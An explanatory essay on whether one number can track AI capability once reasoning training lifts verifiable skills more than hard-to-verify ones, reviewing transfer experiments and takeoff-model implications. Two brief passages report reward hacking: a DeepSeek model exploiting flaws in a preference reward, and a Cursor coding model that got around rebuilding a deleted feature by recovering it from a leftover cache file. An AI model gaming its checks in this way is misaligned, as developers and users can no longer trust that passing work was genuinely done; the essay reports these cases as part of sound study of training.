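# Can one number still measure AI capability? Uneven gains from reasoning training and what they mean for takeoff models

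## Single-number measures of capability and the arrival of reasoning training

Forecasters usually measure an AI model's capability with one number, which they can plot over time and extrapolate. For large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, that number is often effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Other forecasters use an index compiled from many tests. Since late 2024, however, much of the progress has come from a kind of training that works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, chiefly in mathematics and programming. If this training raises some abilities much more than others, one number may no longer describe what a model can do.

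### Pretraining and the case for one number

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For example, given the first five words of "The capital of France is Paris", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the training program computes a loss of about 1.6, the negative logarithm of that probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

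Because people write about nearly everything, a model that predicts their text well has to pick up some grammar, geography, law and arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a combined score on 42 benchmarks for models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The combined score rose steadily with size, and most individual tasks showed fairly smooth gains too. The paper warned against treating the combined score as a rigorous benchmark and listed tasks on which even the largest model struggled, including some reading comprehension tests.

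OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the pattern even more clearly. It compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams written for people, which OpenAI had not specifically trained for. The score on a simulated bar exam rose from around the 10th percentile of human candidates to around the 90th. On the advanced theory test for sommeliers it rose from 46% to 77%, and on a college-level macroeconomics exam from 2 out of 5 to 5. OpenAI attributed these abilities mainly to pretraining, since the later training on human preferences made no difference, on average, to the multiple-choice scores. The extent of a model's pretraining could therefore predict its scores fairly well in subjects as different as law and wine.

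There were exceptions even then. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination or on two English exams, and both models scored below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

### Effective compute and the capability index

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A year later it trains another with twice as many operations, using algorithms that reach the same result with a third of the compute. The new model has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute of the first, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations measured in the first year's algorithms.

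*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally defines the algorithmic factor. If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain. In the example, f(C) is 3. Because the gain can depend on C, an improvement can help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a factor measured at one scale may not hold at another.

A second complication, more important here, is that "performs as well" depends on the task. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured performance by the loss on standard collections of text. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It deliberately excluded improvements made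 after pretraining. Within those limits a single factor makes sense, because there is one objective. But a training method might cut the compute needed for a given mathematics score by a factor of thirty and do nothing for the quality of legal advice. Its algorithmic gain would then be thirty for mathematics and one for legal advice, and a forecaster who used either figure as the overall gain would be choosing which ability counts.

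An index avoids estimating compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, fits results on 41 benchmarks to a single scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and assume a single scale for simplicity. Some support for the assumption comes from a quite different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of time horizon. That is good agreement, but the time horizons come from the evaluation group METR, whose tasks are mostly software work, so it gives little assurance about abilities far from software.

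### Why takeoff models need a capability variable

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the work of AI research. It focuses on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Forecasters can project spending, chips and algorithmic progress with some confidence. To model the loop, they also need to know how much research the resulting AI can do and its uplift, the factor by which it speeds up a given kind of work. The capability variable links the projected inputs to the AI's research ability and uplift.

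*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) works through the reasoning in full. It estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. That time is roughly the required increase in effective compute divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the required increase was 10,000-fold, with anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible. To estimate the growth rate, Davidson simulated investment, hardware, software and the growing contribution of AI itself. The median time across the simulations was about three years.

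This framework treats every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. Davidson also noted that it leaves out data and training environments as separate inputs. That omission was modest in 2023 but became larger when developers began building big collections of checkable problems for models to practise on. The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) already includes two separate skills, coding and research taste (the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and interpret their results). A track is a variable of this kind, with its own level and rate of growth.

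However many tracks a takeoff model has, they must be calibrated on data, and the data are skewed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the trends experts extrapolate depend heavily on what is easy to measure, while the quantity of interest is how close AI is to doing AI research.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, the first of what it called reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In competitive programming, previously a weak spot, o1 reached the 89th percentile and GPT-4o the 11th.

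The method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented training recipes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, and training encourages the attempts that earn more reward. Previously, the reward came from a second neural network that predicted which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with an automatic check.

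OpenAI published few details, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did its reasoning training. Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer in a box. A simple rule compares each boxed answer with the known one, 24. Say four attempts match and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The program subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. This gives correct attempts a score of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the token choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with limits on how far any one step can move the model. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average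 and the problem gives no training signal. For programming problems, a set of tests replaces the known answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without being shown how. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work. This kind of training used a modest amount of compute at first. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model. It also noted that OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, appeared to use ten times as much reasoning training as o1, released only months earlier.

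Gains from reasoning training were uneven from the start. OpenAI reported that people comparing anonymised answers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. DeepSeek's figures are more informative because they follow one model through successive stages of training. Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning raised an intermediate version's AIME score from 59% to 74%, while its scores on two tests of user preference rose from 50 to 56 and fell from 77 to 73. In the final stage, which added rewards based on preferences, those two scores rose by 25 and 17 points and the AIME score barely changed. Guo and colleagues used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. They said that dependable rewards for tasks such as writing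 are hard to construct.

### Verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks

A task is verifiable if its result can be checked easily and reliably with a program, a proof checker or a known answer, as with a sudoku. A task is hard to verify if only skilled people can judge the quality of the result, or if judging it is expensive or slow, as with a research agenda. Most work falls somewhere in between.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easier to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks true quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A proposed diet does badly on speed because it takes a moment to state but years to test. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. Reading unfamiliar code for errors is slow, but checking it is quick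 once someone has written thorough tests.

Having a definite answer is a different property, as Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains. Whether a certain chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, yet finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet fixed formal constraints has no single right answer, and a program can check the constraints easily. (It cannot check whether the poem is any good, so the same piece of writing may be verifiable in one respect and hard to verify in another.)

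It also matters who can check the work, and when. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay on software engineering, separates tasks that a model can check for itself as it works from tasks that only the developer can check during training. A model that can run its own tests has a way to find and repair its mistakes, so easy verification helps both in training and while the model works. The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is not fixed, either. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cautions that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models are good at.

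Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and expects AI's abilities to be jagged as a result. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them were easy to verify. But Wei also observes that benchmarks seldom become popular unless they are easy to verify. The benchmark record therefore shows that AI can solve verifiable tasks, but provides little evidence about how well it does on others.

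### The problem, and Toner's two questions

Suppose a forecaster finds that, during the pretraining years, each ten-point rise in an index came with a certain improvement in both coding and research judgement. Then a new kind of training adds ten points, nearly all from mathematics and code. A forecaster who still relies on the old relationship will infer an improvement in judgement that may not have happened. In a takeoff model this error would compound, because the simulated AI would speed up research that the real system could not yet do well, and so reach the next level too early. A forecaster who looked only at the weak judgement could make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much faster coding would go.

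There is a theoretical reason to expect such a break. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in the two kinds of training. In pretraining, every token carries about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more and receive at most one bit at the end. The essay hypothesizes that this shortage of information will make gains narrower, so that the model gets very good at what developers train it on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, as the essay acknowledges, and some bits are far more useful than others. Its precedents are also only loosely comparable. It cites game-playing systems in which training on one game usually made it harder to learn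 another, but those systems had no broad pretraining to build on. Redwood Research reaches a similar view from experience with recent models, in which taste and judgement seem to improve substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks.

In a 2025 piece for a general audience, Toner, who writes on AI policy, asked where developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems beyond mathematics and coding, and how far gains in the automatically graded areas will carry over to other work. Researchers call improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another "transfer". On the first question, Toner mentioned using one language model to grade another's answers, which is flexible but does not guarantee that the grades reflect real quality. On the second, she saw some transfer already, in habits such as noticing an error and going back, or splitting a problem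 into parts, but stressed how little anyone understood about when it occurs.

She guessed that automatic grading would extend to some more areas, though only a small share of what people want from AI, and that transfer would then be strong enough for small, hand-made sets of examples to cover much of the rest. She left open how small those sets could be. It matters a lot whether a few examples of "manage an online business" are enough or each task within the business needs its own examples.

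Toner's concern was whether progress would stay fast, and a good answer to either question might be enough for that. Measuring capability with a single number requires more, because automatic grading could spread to a dozen new fields while research judgement still lagged. Unless grading comes to cover nearly everything that matters, the number depends on gains in graded fields transferring to ungraded ones.

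## When one number can stand for many abilities

A small example shows what happens to a single measure of capability when gains in graded work carry over only partly to ungraded work. Let P be the compute a developer uses for pretraining and R the compute it uses for reinforcement learning. The resulting model has one ability at verifiable tasks and another at hard-to-verify tasks, which depend on P and R as follows.

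| Change in inputs | Verifiable ability | Hard-to-verify ability |
|---|---|---|
| P rises tenfold | +1 point | +1 point |
| R rises tenfold | +1 point | +0.2 points |
| Both rise tenfold | +2 points | +1.2 points |

The numbers are illustrative, and no experiment lies behind them.

### Effective compute depends on the metric

If the developer raises R tenfold and leaves P alone, verifiable ability rises by 1 point, as it would from a tenfold increase in P. Hard-to-verify ability rises only as much as it would if P increased by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. After another tenfold rise in R, the equivalent increases in P are 100-fold and about 2.5-fold in total. Effective compute is therefore P × R when measured by verifiable ability and P × R^0.2 when measured by hard-to-verify ability, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

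Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this kind of figure a compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare improvements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, but warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean an improvement is as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, they estimated that training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which produced InstructGPT, had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others.

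Gains from reasoning training also vary across tasks, though less widely. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's models, then uses it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. On a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to about nine times the compute, and tenfold is a reasonable central estimate for the mathematics and science benchmarks with enough data. Reasoning models barely improved on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken, so the multiplier there was close to 1. One Claude model's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions, although both have known answers.

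These figures are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and because the gains come from longer thinking as well as training. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in its collection showed essentially no improvement, which would support using a single number if benchmarks were representative of ordinary work. But benchmarks favour checkable tasks, so the share of ordinary work that reasoning training doesn't improve is probably larger.

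Even when the tasks are identical, a forecaster's estimate of how much training helps can depend on the metric. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with a single correct solution. They scored each model by the chance that one attempt succeeds and by the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. More reinforcement learning substantially raised the single-attempt score. In the larger models, it left the 16-attempt score nearly flat or sometimes slightly lower, and extra pretraining often improved that score more.

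### When one number is enough

Now suppose the developer always spends a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Each tenfold increase in the budget then raises both inputs tenfold, which adds 2 points to verifiable ability and 1.2 points to hard-to-verify ability. A forecaster who plots hard-to-verify ability against verifiable ability gets a straight line with a slope of 0.6, and can predict either ability exactly from the other without knowing that two inputs drive them.

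The line predicts poorly when the mix of P and R changes. If the developer holds P fixed and raises R tenfold, verifiable ability rises by 1 point. The forecaster then expects the other ability to rise by 0.6 points, but it rises by only 0.2.

The ratio between the inputs can change, as long as R grows by the same factor each time P grows tenfold. If that factor were 100, the two abilities would gain 3 and 1.4 points with each tenfold growth in P, and the plot would again be a straight line, with a different slope.

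One number can also work when the inputs move independently. Suppose a tenfold rise in P added 1 point to verifiable ability and 0.4 to hard-to-verify ability, while a tenfold rise in R added 0.5 and 0.2. Hard-to-verify ability would then rise 0.4 points for each point of verifiable ability, whichever input the developer increased. One number could therefore predict both abilities, even though one lags far behind the other. A single number starts to fail when the size of the lag depends on which input grew.

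The general condition for one number to suffice is that either every input affects all the abilities in the same ratios or the inputs move together. If p and r are the logarithms of P and R, verifiable ability is a₁p + b₁r, and hard-to-verify ability is a₂p + b₂r, this means that either a₁/a₂ = b₁/b₂ or r is always the same linear function of p.

Real inputs interact, which the example ignores. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute added a fixed amount to the puzzle score, as in the example, at least until the models neared the top of the scale. But the amount was larger for models with more pretraining. They saw the same pattern in a billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text. The gain from a better algorithm can also grow with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that replacing an older network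 design with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at thirty times that. Interactions like these make the condition demanding, because the ratios have to match at every level of P and R that developers actually reach.

### How the mix has changed

Until about September 2024, the inputs moved roughly together in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had about 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute, which covers reinforcement learning and other later training. Post-training then grew much faster, by one estimate tenfold every four months. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes a nearly pure case, in which OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so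 that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have started from the later GPT-4.1, which would make the case less pure. The forecaster's straight line no longer holds when the inputs diverge in this way.

That pace could not last because, as Epoch AI pointed out, post-training would soon take up as much compute as everything else, and could then grow only as fast as the whole budget. In early 2026 Redwood Research expected a large increase in training compute that year, probably mostly in pretraining. If that happens, a forecaster who learned the relationship between the two abilities from the reasoning years will make the opposite mistake and underestimate gains in hard-to-verify ability. In the example, hard-to-verify ability gained 0.2 points for each point of verifiable ability during those years, but a rise in P then adds a full point to each.

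The mix might eventually settle. Shen and colleagues estimated from their chess results that the best share of a fixed budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. That change is slow compared with the one that began in 2024. If a developer followed such a rule, its inputs would grow nearly in step, and one number might work tolerably again. This is weak evidence, though, because the models were tiny and the rule maximises the single-attempt score on puzzles. A developer who cared more about hard-to-verify work would presumably choose another split.

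### Why an automatic check helps twice

The example assumes, without explaining why, that R has a larger effect on verifiable ability. Part of the reason, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues, is that when a check is easy to run, developers can train the model on it and the model can use it again while working.

Developers can also create checks in bulk. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes one method in its announcement *Introducing Composer 2.5*. An agent deletes one feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, leaving the rest intact. The model in training must rebuild the feature and is rewarded when the tests pass again. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it did for its previous model. The checks were imperfect, since the model sometimes found a way around the work. In one case it recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover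 cache file.

A model that can check its results while working can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat. This makes a large difference on long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly about 8% of the time without any check. If a test reveals each error and the model gets one more try at that step, with the same odds, its success rate rises to about 88%, even though it is no more skilled at any single step. Greenblatt observes that current models often make poor decisions and fail to notice, but that this matters much less on tasks with good tests because the models can keep iterating.

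Some tasks have only the training-time advantage. A developer can grade a model's forecast of an election that has already taken place, but the model cannot look up the result while it is forecasting. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops a lot from tasks the model can check itself to tasks only the developer can check, and much less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, a good part of the advantage on verifiable work comes from the model being able to check its work as it goes. Better transfer from reinforcement learning would not remove that part, but giving the model a way to test its work on other tasks might.

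It also means the example leaves out an input, the compute a model uses while working, which helps more on tasks where answers can be checked. Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gains of one Claude reasoning model.

### Tasks that need new ideas

How much a task depends on new ideas doesn't determine how easy the result is to check. A proof checker can verify a proof in seconds even if finding the proof took a new idea. Cataloguing an archive takes little invention, but only an experienced archivist can tell whether the catalogue is good.

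Greenblatt keeps the two apart because trial and repair is a poor way to find ideas. Good tests can guide a model through thousands of small corrections, but they are less help when the whole design has to be right from the start, as in software that runs across many machines at once or relies heavily on clever algorithms. His own trials fit this. With an easy check available, models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two very large software projects. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, but where people had already optimised the existing solution, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly adjusted details, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. One research task is thin evidence. Still, the difference cannot be due to verifiability, because all three tasks had it. (Greenblatt's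 very long time-horizon estimates accordingly apply only to software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.)

This complicates any comparison between verifiable and hard-to-verify work. If the hard-to-verify tasks in a study also require more invention, as research tasks tend to, either difference could cause a gap in performance. A fair test would compare tasks that require similar amounts of invention but differ in how easy they are to check.

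### Finding a common unit

To say that mathematics improved more than legal writing, a forecaster needs a unit that means the same thing in both, and most scores do not provide one. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not by how much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measurement, argues that AI scores mostly have the same limitation. They rank models fairly well, but the distances between scores depend on choices that the data do not settle.

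Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 73% in one domain and from 88% to 95% in another. Which domain improved more depends on which of three reasonable measures we use. In percentage points, the first domain improved far more. The odds of a correct answer rose by nearly the same factor in both, about 2.7 in the first and 2.6 in the second. The share of wrong answers fell by 46% in the first and 58% in the second, so by that measure the second improved more.

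Coarse grading can distort a comparison further. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models the same task, reproducing an experiment from an AI safety paper, and checked their attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded simply as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. This was only one task, and mostly a programming one. But people often judge hard-to-verify work by whether they could use the result, and that pass-or-fail judgment can hide years of improvement.

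Measuring gains in standard deviations of the scores across models gives different abilities a common unit, but it can hide the difference a forecaster is looking for. Suppose that over three years the mathematics score of new models rises steadily from 10 to 90 while the writing score rises steadily from 50 to 60. If models are released evenly over the period, the spread in mathematics is eight times as large, so both scores improve by the same 3.5 standard deviations. An index such as the ECI avoids this problem, but the intervals on its scale depend on the curve its designers assume between capability and score, and according to the essay, a quite different curve fits the data about equally well.

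Human working time uses the same unit in every profession, but the result depends on whose time a researcher measures. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's software, METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to time the tasks. It also isn't obvious that each extra hour represents an equal gain in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so counting in minutes makes that single update a bigger advance than everything before it. Counting in doublings makes it about 1.3 steps, which is easier to believe. The essay favors economic measures such as willingness to pay. These show what an improvement is worth to buyers, which is useful to know but can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

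Equivalent compute depends least on how the scores are scaled, because a forecaster only has to establish when two models perform equally well. In the example, someone could stretch or squeeze the hard-to-verify scale in any way that preserved the ranking, and a tenfold rise in R would still be worth 1.6 times the pretraining. The method does require a curve of performance against pretraining compute in each domain, and few such curves exist for hard-to-verify work. Where pretraining barely changes a score, the equivalent can also be so large that it would require more text than anyone has. Finally, equivalent compute measures the value of one input in terms of another, not how much more useful work a model can do.

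A forecaster can test whether one number is enough by looking for reversals in rank, which doesn't require a common unit across tasks. Suppose two models in the example start out identical, then one gets ten times the reinforcement learning and the other gets three times the pretraining. The first gains 1 point on verifiable tasks and 0.2 on hard-to-verify tasks, while the second gains about 0.5 on both. The first model is now better at verifiable tasks and worse at hard-to-verify ones, so no single number can give both rankings. In real data, the reversal would have to be too large to be noise, and finding none would prove little if pretraining and reinforcement learning had always increased together.

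## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other abilities

The example above assumed that reinforcement learning raises hard-to-verify ability a fifth as much as verifiable ability. Researchers measure how much carries over by testing a model on other subjects before and after training it on one. Since 2025 several groups have done this with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results range from broad improvement to losses, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they trained the models and what the models could already do.

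### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved on the other tasks. Training method predicted whether gains would carry over better than model size, design or data did. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to carry their gains over to other tasks. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

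Developers who choose reinforcement learning may also make other choices differently, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison as well. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining, and used the same mathematics problems for both methods. They fine-tuned one copy on solutions written by a larger model, keeping only those with the right final answer, and trained another with reinforcement learning, using only the known answers.

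| Average score on four tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved mathematics by nearly the same amount, so the subject alone can't explain their different effects on other abilities. Fine-tuning lowered the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6. On instruction following, the fine-tuned model fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the reinforcement-learning model stayed at about 70.

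A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which requires little change to how it writes about anything else. Fine-tuning trains it to match every word of another model's answers, including habits of wording that don't affect correctness. Huan and colleagues found that the words whose ranking changed most after reinforcement learning were connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning also changed the ranking of many words irrelevant to the task. The model's internal representations of mathematics problems also shifted less than half as far under reinforcement learning as under fine-tuning. On tasks needing little reasoning, however, the two shifts were almost equal even though the scores were 32 points apart, so the size of the shift explains only part of the difference.

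Later work also finds that the reward matters, but its evidence against imitation is mixed. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on proofs and found gains on other benchmarks only when the reward depended on correctness. Rewarding the format alone lowered the average by 0.03 points, and random rewards lowered it by 1.33. Fine-tuning on 100,000 correct proofs did not transfer either. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced Huan and colleagues' fine-tuning result with short training but not with longer training. The apparent weakness of imitation may therefore come partly from stopping training early.

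One test, a planning benchmark called ACPBench, also makes the transfer from reinforcement learning look larger than it probably was. The model's score on it rose from 10.7 to 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3 for the same model before this training, so much of the gain was probably the model learning to give its answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning rises by about 10 points, compared with 26 in mathematics. Huan and colleagues' transfer index is even more sensitive to this test because it uses gains relative to the starting score. Leaving ACPBench out lowers the index from about 80% of the gain in mathematics to about 15%.

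### When gains fade outside the training field

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. It used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Results varied very widely around the averages. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 points on both. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training fields, but eight also got worse inside them. Those eight can't show whether gains transfer to other fields, because they made no gains in the fields they were trained on.

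Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment avoids some of this. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained three copies on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions from other subjects. No copy improved significantly across the fields it wasn't trained on. Mathematics training did help with code, but training on either mathematics or code lowered scores on tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics and got worse at knowledge-intensive tests.

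Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, so practice in one helps with the other. Legal and medical questions don't share that structure, even with each other. This explanation is plausible, but some of the tests are poor evidence for it. In the comparison of existing models, a finance model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The questions can be answered yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score about a third, and both versions of the model were probably failing to answer in a form the grader accepted.

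The result also depends on the starting model. The mathematics run raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered other scores by 1.8. When Hu and colleagues repeated it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mathematics scores rose by 6.5 points and other scores by 1.4, and both gains were statistically significant. They count this as further evidence of weak transfer, which is fair given how small the 1.4-point gain is, but the effect on other scores did change from negative to positive.

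### Fields that need their own data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of checkable problems in six fields. For each field, they trained a separate copy of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems, and they trained another copy on all 18,000. The table gives each copy's gain in points over the original model. "Simulation" means predicting what a program will do without running it, and "tables" means answering questions about tabular data.

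| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
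| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Mathematics scores improved whichever field the model trained on, and science problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Logic scores rose by 25 points with training on logic, but by less than 5 with training on any other field. On one kind of grid puzzle, logic training raised the share solved from 4.1% to 42.2%, while training on any other single field raised it to no more than 4.7%.

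The study's proposed explanation for the difference is pretraining. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can draw out ability the model already has. Logic puzzles and data tables are rarer, so the model has to learn something new from practice. The study did not measure how much of each field the pretraining data contained, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a rise in mathematics scores after training on something else is weak evidence of general improvement, because almost any training would raise them.

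The results also depended on the difficulty of the tests and the training problems. Training in other fields helped with easy programming exercises but helped much less on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test. Training only on difficult mathematics problems raised the score on one competition test by 6 points compared with training on a mixture, but lowered the score on an easy programming test by 9 points.

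The Guru study may slightly overstate transfer, because for each run it kept the saved version with the best average across all the tests. Even so, it found little transfer into logic, simulation or tables. In the last row, training on all six fields together worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, which is encouraging for developers. A field that gains little from training on mathematics can still improve quickly once someone builds enough checkable problems for it.

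### Why the experiments disagree

All three groups found that mathematics training can help with programming. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found mathematics the most useful of four training fields, and database queries the least connected to the others. But it compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, which can improve without a matching change in actual accuracy.

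The results conflict on more distant tasks, where Huan and colleagues saw gains and Hu and colleagues saw losses. The starting models probably account for much of this. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, and it gained 26 points in mathematics. Hu and colleagues began with one that had already learned to reason by imitation, and it gained 3 points, which left very little improvement to carry over to other tasks. The first round of reinforcement learning also teaches a model habits that help on almost any test, such as working in steps and finishing with a clear answer, and the model needs to learn these only once.

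If this is right, transfer should be strong at first and then weaken. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training field widened during training and then levelled off. A forecaster who measured transfer on a fresh base model would then overestimate the transfer from the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

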